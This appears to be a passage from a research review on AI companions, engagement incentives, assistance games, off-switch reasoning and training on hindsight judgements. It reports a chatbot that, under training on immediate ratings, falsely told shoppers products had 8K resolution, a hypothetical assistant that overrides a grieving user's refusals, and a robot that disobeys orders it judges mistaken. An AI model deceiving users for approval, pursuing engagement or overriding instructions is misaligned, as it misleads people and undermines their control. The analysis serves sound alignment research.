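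Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether liking and wanting moved in different directions within individuals. For each participant, they estimated one trend in how likeable and engaging the model seemed (liking) and another in separation distress (wanting). Both rose in 45% of people, and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less.

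That 23% includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of warmth. The method also classifies each trend only as up or down, however small the change. Much of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good, and some of it may have been ordinary sadness at the loss. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

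To measure attachment without relying on self-reports, the researchers let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took time but earned no extra money. After four weeks, 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI in only one session, and the four-week group was also keener on AI companionship. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single session.

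Warmth did no measurable harm to health either. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. This fits the advice trial's finding that talking about a problem helped no more than talking about a hobby. We can't infer much about lonely people who talk to a companion for hours from four weeks of short conversations with the general public. But the warm versions did make people want more of these conversations, even though they had no detectable benefit.

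### Other trials, including some that found benefits

A much shorter conversation can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI. They then assigned each participant a partner at random. After five minutes with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This happened whichever partner they had originally chosen.

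Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. These figures come from a questionnaire, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to afterwards.

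Some of this change looks like learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger also found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. Someone who learns that her expectations were wrong has a good reason to change her mind. But she can't learn in five minutes what years of confiding in an AI would do to her friendships.

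*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a longer period, surveying 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and questioning 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the large number who dropped out, but they can't rule out from a survey that people turned to the app because their lives were getting worse.

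Some studies have also found benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness" (2024) that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, and that this continued over a week of daily use. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they designed for mental health treatment, on adults with clinical symptoms. After four weeks, depression and anxiety had fallen more among its users than among people on a waiting list. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), cites research in which companions improved the long-term wellbeing of people who already had moderate social networks. It also notes that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make someone more confident in the real one.

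These results don't contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, who studied a general-purpose model and mostly healthy people. Their mood ratings also show that people can feel better after each conversation without any lasting gain. Therabot's developers aimed to reduce symptoms, not to keep users talking, which may be part of why it worked.

### Testing criteria for legitimate influence

Teachers and therapists change what people want, so a ban on influence would prevent much of the help people look for. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) accepts that relationships with AI will change people's preferences, but notes that legitimate change is hard to separate from undue influence. A useful criterion should rule out the assistant that replaced our user's friends, but allow a chatbot to help a heavy drinker lose his taste for drink.

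Carroll and colleagues propose that a system's behaviour should be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the table of evenings, this rules out both plans that change her preferences, since they score 8 and 4 by her earlier preferences, against 12 for leaving her alone. But it would also rule out helping the drinker recover if recovery is worse than doing nothing by his present preferences. He may want to lose his fondness for drink, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about one's own preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test, so following it would often mean doing nothing in practice.

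They suggest five constraints instead. One is that the person should endorse the outcome when she looks back. The drinker probably would, but so would our user, because she now judges by her new preferences. Another is that the person's immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is and values should fit together. The assistant could satisfy this by wearing down the user's belief that friendship matters, whereas the drinker may have to go through months of inner conflict first.

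A third constraint limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. The assistant would violate this constraint if it had changed her preferences enough. But someone has to decide what to compare her with, and Kanwal and Tran concede that what a person would have wanted without the system is a poor standard in cases such as addiction. The constraint also restricts large improvements as much as large losses.

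Their fourth constraint forbids a system from increasing a person's factual errors. It rules out telling our user at breakfast that her friends never liked her, but it doesn't rule out being good company every evening. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a related distinction for moral preferences. It would have an AI follow changes that come from thinking over more information, and treat random variation differently. If the drinker's preferences change because he learns what alcohol is doing to his liver, the change meets both standards.

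The fifth constraint handles the two cases best. When a system is unsure what someone really wants, it should protect her ability to choose differently later. Our user's friends will stop calling if she keeps turning them down, so the assistant would be closing off an option she might want back. Giving up alcohol usually leaves a person with more options. The constraint can't be absolute, since people are often right to marry or move abroad even though these choices also close off options.

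None of these constraints covers who gains from the change. A company whose chatbot helps someone stop drinking may lose a customer, while the assistant earned a point for every evening she spent with it instead of her friends. That incentive is a reason to demand better evidence that she benefits, though it doesn't prove the influence was wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest that when a conversation turns emotional, the AI should encourage the user to contact other people as well. This would be easy to add, but a company that scores its assistant by time spent talking would have a reason to leave it out.

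## Learning a richer model from the person's own responses

On the evening after the funeral, the home assistant treated its user's refusals as signs of low mood. A different design would treat all her responses as evidence about what she wants. The assistant would aim to serve her wishes, but it would start out unsure what they were and have to learn them from what she does.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

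Inverse reward learning, which researchers usually call inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. For example, if someone walks past two cafés to reach a third, she probably prefers the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

The inference needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The strictest is that people always do what is best by their own goals. Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational:

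probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

The person nearly always picks the best action when β is close to 0, and picks at random when β is very large. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that RLHF uses to train a reward model, so learning from comparisons between two answers is a simple case of inverse reward learning. But RLHF mostly learns what labellers prefer in an answer, while the home assistant has to learn what one person wants this evening.

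Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in copying the inferred reward into a machine. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should want her to have coffee, but copying her reward would make it want coffee for itself. The less obvious flaw is that the standard method assumes people act as they would if no robot were watching. Someone who wants help tomorrow might slow down, explain each step and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, which is an inefficient way to make one cup but teaches the robot well.

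### The assistance game

Their alternative is now known as an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of world states *s*, and rules for how the players' actions change the state
- the actions available to the human (*a*ᴴ) and to the robot (*a*ᴿ)
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human cares about, and which only she knows
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players
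- starting probabilities for *s* and θ, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count

Both players try to maximise the total reward. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but teaching and learning are worthwhile because the robot can help more once it knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and the probability it assigns to each possible θ.

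A small example shows why people should teach the robot what they want instead of just pleasing themselves. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she just pleases herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later.

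In the same way, a user who half enjoyed a joke might still ask for silence to prevent thirty more. A robot that assumed her request reflected only her opinion of that joke would overestimate how much she disliked it.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the action is worth *U* to her and switching off is worth 0, a robot that knew *U* would gain nothing by waiting. Waiting would be worth *pU*, where *p* is the chance that she lets it act, and this is never more than the larger of *U* and 0. But suppose the robot thinks *U* is +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, and she knows which. Acting at once is then worth 1.0 on average, while waiting is worth 1.6, because she will stop the robot whenever the action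 would harm her.

This benefit shrinks when the robot is more certain of *U* or the person often stops good actions by mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the robot's best choice as depending on both its uncertainty and the person's rationality.

### One evening, worked through

Suppose the home assistant considers two possibilities, that its user wants company or that she wants quiet. The numbers are invented.

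| | She wants company | She wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that she replies tersely | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Value of trying to cheer her up | +2 | −3 |
| Value of leaving her alone | −1 | +2 |

She replies tersely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants quiet becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47

A second terse reply raises it to 0.75. At each stage the assistant can cheer her up, leave her alone, or ask which she would prefer. If she answers truthfully, it can do the right thing, which is worth 2 in either case. Her effort and irritation at being asked subtract 0.3, so asking is worth 1.7.

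| Terse replies so far | Probability of "wants quiet" | Cheering | Leaving alone | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | **1.00** | −0.40 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.33 | **0.40** | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.77 | **1.26** | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −2.57 | **1.74** | 1.70 |

The bold figures mark the better choice if the assistant can't ask. That choice switches to leaving her alone once the probability that she wants quiet passes 0.375. This happens after one terse reply, when she is still slightly more likely to want company, because intruding on someone who wants quiet does more harm than leaving her alone when she wants company. If the assistant can ask, asking is the best option until the third terse reply, when it should go silent without asking, whereas the actual device made thirty-one attempts.

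Even listening has some value. If the assistant says hello and waits for one reply before choosing, its expected result rises from 1.00 to 1.22.

None of this works unless "wants quiet" is among the possibilities, which it wasn't for the actual device. If its probability starts at zero, no number of terse replies can raise it, but if it starts at 1%, four terse replies would make leaving her alone the better choice.

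The assistant can calculate which state she is in, but somebody still had to assign a value of −3 to intruding on her grief. Neth doubts that telling a system to learn people's preferences avoids the problem of proxies, because under standard assumptions this amounts to learning their utility functions, which seems no easier than constructing a good proxy. That is a fair objection to anyone who promises a complete model of a person, but the assistant needs only a rough idea of which mistake is worse to choose between a joke and silence.

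### From two possibilities to a whole house

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

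A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a separate search program uses these estimates to plan the assistant's actions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

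It also helped real players finish with fewer actions. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players particularly liked how it used corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The team also tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place more blocks. The home assistant's score has the same fault, because it rewards cheering her up but not an evening that goes well without the assistant's help.

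What house a person wants is much easier to learn than what makes their life go well, because the blueprint stays fixed and a program can check every block against it during training. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, then having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the conversation achieved it. A chatbot would then gain nothing by merely fooling the simulated user. But for a task such as comforting someone, the judge's verdict is another proxy.

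### When a question is worth asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to conversation. A language model writes several guesses about what a user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation so far. The program then simulates likely answers to a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in what it does next is worth more than the user's trouble in answering, which is the comparison in the table above.

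They tested the method, REVOIR, in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR even did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

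Some other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user. Asking our user for her favourite composers might tell the assistant a lot about her, but wouldn't help it decide whether to play music tonight.

Sometimes it is better to make a reasonable attempt and accept correction than to ask first. In a second test, on 2,000 ambiguous questions, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer. With those users, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the comparison methods needed more. Attempting first makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, such as playing a song the user can stop. It is riskier with a joke about funerals, which she can't unhear, and even small corrections add up over an evening.

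Extra reasoning did not reliably make models better at judging when to ask for clarification. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it mostly asked for very little clarification and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to choose between asking, answering, and giving several answers that cover different interpretations. The home assistant could sometimes take a similar third option by dimming the lights and mentioning once that it is there if she wants company.

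These experiments used simulated users, who reply whenever the program asks, but a grieving woman may ignore the question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore studies how much a model can recover of what people leave unsaid, depending on how much they left out and how much they are willing to interact.

### What different responses reveal

Most people won't answer many questions, so an assistant also has to learn from what they do anyway. A response is stronger evidence when it is much more likely under one explanation than another. In the example, a terse reply is 3.5 times as likely if she wants quiet. Suppose "turn that off, I want to be alone" is forty times as likely. Hearing it once would raise the probability that she wants quiet from 0.20 to 0.91, the same as three terse replies.

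| Response | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correction ("turn that off") | What was wrong, and often what to do instead | It comes after the mistake, and people get tired of correcting |
| Refusal ("not now") | That she doesn't want this help at this moment | She may object to the help, the timing or the helper |
| Edit to a drafted message | Which words she would change | She may leave a bad draft alone because she is tired |
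| Tone of voice | A change in mood that she hasn't mentioned | She may be ill, busy or annoyed with someone else |
| Facial expression | A reaction that takes her no effort to report | The link between faces and feelings is weak, and people smile politely |
| Follow-up message | What happened after she took the advice | Satisfied and disappointed people may both stop writing |

Corrections and follow-up messages are the most informative responses because they contain reasons, but they are rare. A camera can record a facial expression every second, so a designer who wants plenty of data will be tempted to rely on expressions, even though they are weaker evidence. A model that treats a thousand similar frames as independent evidence will soon become overconfident.

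Some developers now train models on follow-up messages, often simulated ones. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, one method bases its training preferences on simulated future turns, so a reply can be rewarded for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Another optimises whole simulated conversations for a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement. Both take more account of later turns than standard RLHF does. But if engagement is part of the reward, training again favours replies that keep people talking.

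It also matters whether a system treats a response as evidence or as reward. If the assistant loses a point for each complaint, it gains by making complaints less likely, such as by asking for feedback only when the user is in a good mood. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by avoiding evidence of it. A company that trains on follow-up messages gets this advantage only if it uses them to estimate users' goals, rather than simply rewarding friendly messages.

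### The same behaviour, opposite goals

All of this depends on assumptions about how people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

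Our user says "not now" to every offer. She may want quiet and act sensibly to get it. She may want company and reliably do the opposite of what would get it. Or she may want nothing in particular and refuse by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and observing more evenings won't separate them, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything she will ever do.

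Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations, but this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite only requires two minus signs, one for each part, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts, such as that she values doing whatever she does and always succeeds, are probably simpler than the sensible one, which has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate.

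The authors leave open the possibility that a machine could learn what people want. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. One might be that someone who calmly and repeatedly refuses something usually doesn't want it.

Language models have probably picked up many such assumptions from human writing, which makes the problem less severe in practice than in the theorem. Asking her doesn't fully solve it, because her answer is also behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

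### Wrong and confident

People may hide what they want out of politeness, so it is risky to assume that their answers are sincere. Suppose that when our user wants quiet, there is a chance *p* that she tells the assistant to carry on anyway. Asking at the start of the evening is then worth 1.7 − *p*. If she hides her wish half the time, asking is worth 1.2, which is still better than cheering her up at once. If she hides it more than 70% of the time, asking is worse.

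That calculation assumes the assistant knows how polite she is. If it believes she always tells the truth, one "no, carry on" reduces the probability that she wants quiet to zero, and nothing she does later can raise it.

Smiles can mislead the assistant in the same way. After one terse reply, the probability that she wants quiet is 0.47, and the assistant should leave her alone. Then she smiles. If its model puts the chance of smiling at a joke at 60% for people who want company and 40% for people who want quiet, the probability falls to 0.37, just low enough for the assistant to start joking again. If those percentages are wrong, it may have resumed joking because of a polite smile.

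Leaving a feature out of a model can do more damage than getting a number in it wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and does what it calculates is best. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, the robot can do better by disobeying some of them, provided its model of her is right.

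If the robot's model of a person's preferences lacks something she cares about, the robot obeys her less than it should. Suppose a home assistant describes each action only by how cheering it is: a joke scores 1, silence 0 and a gloomy remark −1. The joke is best if she likes cheerfulness and the gloomy remark is best if she dislikes it, so silence is never the best action, however strong her preference. When she orders the assistant to be silent, it can't use this model to explain the order as a sensible choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries on.

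Extra, irrelevant features make the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving it a more complex model than seems necessary. They also propose using the person's first order to test the model. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a common method, should nearly always obey that order. If it calculates that it should disobey, its model is probably missing something and it should defer to the person.

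The standard assistance game can't represent an assistant that alters its user's preferences, because θ never changes.

### Does knowing more about someone help?

Companies already offer chatbots that remember their users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effects of this. The analysis included 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations (memory), or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life, habits and personality (survey).

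People rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them, but personalisation made little or no difference on most other outcomes.

| Outcome | Memory, compared with no personal information | Survey, compared with no personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, competence and appropriateness | No difference | No difference |
| Closeness to the chatbot | No difference | No difference |
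| Willingness to take its advice on the first day | Lower | Lower |
| Impossible suggestions accepted in a final task | No difference | No difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted in that task | More | No difference |
| Personal details in people's messages | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Regret about sharing information | No difference | No difference |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice afterwards | No difference | Higher |

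In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and saw it as more useful and competent as the week went on. Talking to it every day seems to have mattered more than how much information it had about them. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't rise, even for the chatbot that had five days to learn about the person.

The lower willingness to take advice on the first day is surprising, because personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same instructions to personalise its replies, and the researchers acknowledge that those instructions may account for the difference. By the end of the week,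 the survey group had largely caught up.

The higher comfort with human experts was the only difference in the table that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They did not apply this correction to exploratory results such as advice uptake. They had planned for groups of 380 to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations but ended up with about 330 people in each, so they could easily have missed smaller benefits. The main results also include no measure of wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health in their companionship trial, and memory of earlier conversations made no difference to those outcomes either.

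This is a better test of adding facts about a person than of learning what she wants. The researchers told the chatbots to use what people had said and not to speculate beyond it. They also set the topic each day, so the chatbots had little chance to discover that someone would rather discuss something else, or nothing. The home assistant might learn from a profile that its user is sociable and loves a certain playlist, and become more confident that she wants to hear it after the funeral, even if she doesn't.

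### Machine love

A designer who accepts that a model of a person needs assumptions might look for them in psychology. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, criticises machine learning for relying on revealed preferences, the idea that people's choices show what they truly want. On this view, addiction is impossible, because anyone who keeps scrolling must prefer to scroll. Lehman argues that the idea breaks down as companies get better at making products that attract us without meeting the needs that draw us to them.

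The proposed alternative is a machine that practises love as a skill. It would act to support a person's growth, without having to feel anything or pretend to. It would follow four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care for the person, responsiveness to her, respect for her autonomy and aspirations, and growing knowledge of her.

Lehman illustrated the problem with a simulation called Maslow's Gridworld, based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The simulated person tries to meet her most basic unmet need first, starting with physical needs and moving up through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, the realisation of her potential. The places on the grid that serve a need differ in how attractive they are and how quickly they satisfy it. In a supportive world, the most attractive places are also the most satisfying. In an adversarial world,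 Lehman adds very attractive places that seem to offer belonging but satisfy the need slowly, like a social media feed for someone who is lonely. She stays at these places longer, which a system that measured engagement would record as success.

The simulation shows clearly how engagement and flourishing can diverge, but not how often they do, because Lehman wrote the rules that make them diverge. Lehman doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true, only that it is richer than revealed preferences.

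A psychological theory could supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs. With one, the assistant might consider that its user wants a distraction tonight but needs her sister. But a theory can be as rigid as a score. An assistant that relied on Maslow's hierarchy might interpret silence after a funeral as an unmet need for belonging and offer more company, as the device did without a theory.

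Fromm's principle of respect is the best protection against this, since the assistant would have to accept "not now" even when its theory of her needs suggests otherwise. But respect can conflict with care, as it would if she turned everyone away for weeks, and the four principles include no rule for weighing one against another. Lehman prefers this kind of judgement to reducing flourishing to a single metric, and argues that language models encode enough knowledge of psychology to begin exercising it. Developers would still need a way to tell whether a model had judged well.

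## Later judgement as a target, and who decides

One way to check whether an assistant judged well is to ask the person again once she knows how things turned out. A month after the assistant told our user that her sister was being greedy, she can say whether the conversation helped. Several researchers want to train chatbots on this later judgement instead of on approval in the moment. But a month is a long time to wait for a training signal, and somebody has to choose when to ask and what to do if her later view conflicts with her earlier one.

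### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how following it will turn out, and the conversation has just influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

Suppose our user is thinking of sending her sister an ultimatum about the house. Success is worth 5 to her, failure is worth −10, and the real chance of success is 30%. If the assistant assures her that her sister will back down, she may put the chance at 80%. She then expects the ultimatum to be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she sends it and rates the advice highly. If the assistant gives her the honest figure, she expects the ultimatum to be worth −5.5 and drops the idea, which has a value of 0. The false reply therefore scores higher than the honest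 one (2 against 0) when judged by her expectations at the time, but lower (−5.5 against 0) when judged by average results.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer them for the sake of training would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences:

1. A real or simulated user asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts the outcome of that decision.
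4. An evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, sees the outcome and then judges the conversation.
5. Developers train the chatbot on these judgements, much as they do in RLHF.

The world model can be wrong. But if developers keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating.

The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During ordinary training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot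 claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction and scores both rose.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained models and rated it after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the model again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
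|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two models apart until they knew the outcome. Outside the shop, the training raised the average score on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

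This is good evidence that knowing the outcome removes an incentive to mislead people about facts. But the participants learned the outcome within minutes, and it was a fact anyone could look up. To judge advice about the ultimatum, a world model would have to predict how a particular woman will react to it. If the model wrongly predicted that ultimatums work, the chatbot would learn to recommend them sincerely. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold over many stages will need a more flexible kind of simulation.

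### Surveys in place of clicks

Social media companies have tried for years to rank posts by what people say they value as well as by what they click. Their surveys usually appear straight after a post, so they measure considered opinion more than later judgement. Still, these experiments show what can happen when developers replace a proxy with a better one.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked American Twitter users about the top ten posts in their usual feed and the top ten in a chronological one. Twitter's algorithm, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction, chose posts that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. Users liked its choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18).

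The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's feed did, and it was less partisan and hostile. But it achieved this almost entirely by dropping posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers' feelings towards either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

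The third feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person. A platform with many more posts might find civil ones from opponents that people would like to read. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile without pushing readers further towards their own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) is also more encouraging. Feeds that young adults arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did, yet exposed them to opposing views about as often.

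How a company asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the baseline by 48% to 29%, while those who set up a feed by hand were almost evenly split. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where staff from seven platforms discussed similar problems. Several platforms found it hard to get any answer but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and one reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

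Surveys can still improve a product. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matches their interests. Meta trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the prediction as one input to the ranking. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta does not report any measure of how users' lives were going.

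Researchers who measured wellbeing have mostly found no change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general wellbeing. The clearest successes had narrower aims. One platform told the workshop that reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers is possible, but increasing general wellbeing is quite difficult.

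Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a different substitute for engagement. For six months, they used software to change people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, promoting posts that seemed constructive or likely to bridge divides. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group. The changes reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations but did not affect wellbeing. People also reported more negative experiences, so although their feeds had improved by the researchers' standard, it isn't clear that they found them better.

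These null results don't prove that feeds are harmless. Some effects may take years to appear, or may affect only a few vulnerable people and not show up in an average. Facebook once removed several quality safeguards, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active than other users, but after two years it was less active. If Facebook had stopped the test after a month, it would have misjudged even its own commercial interests.

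### One verdict for six hundred replies

Suppose the home assistant gives our user twenty replies a day for a month, then asks whether it has helped, and she says no. Deciding which of the six hundred replies training should discourage is the credit-assignment problem. It is harder here than in a game, because much else happened to her that month. Denton and colleagues point out that such influences make it hard to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour, and that the evidence usually arrives too late to affect the model's development.

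A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If that difference came from six hundred equally important replies, detecting the effect of one reply would take 600² times as many people, or over two billion per group. Training needs far less data because it can pool similar replies from many conversations, but developers still need some way to give feedback on individual replies before the monthly judgement.

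Anderson and colleagues propose three signals for this purpose. Their example of the problem is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed messages. Telling her once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but repeating it for weeks may keep her from facing the truth. The table adds the most likely weakness of each signal.

| Signal | What earns a good score | Cost | Likely weakness |
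|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in each reply | Helping her tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider the other person's view, and comforting her without endorsing her account | Lowest, once psychologists have checked that the markers predict real outcomes | The model learns phrases that trigger the markers |
| A model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation | A reply after which the predicted outcome improves | Higher, because it needs conversations with known outcomes | The chatbot exploits errors in the prediction |
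| Comparison of whole conversations | A conversation that ends in more clarity or less regret than another | Highest, because people must report outcomes over time | The two people may differ in luck or circumstances |

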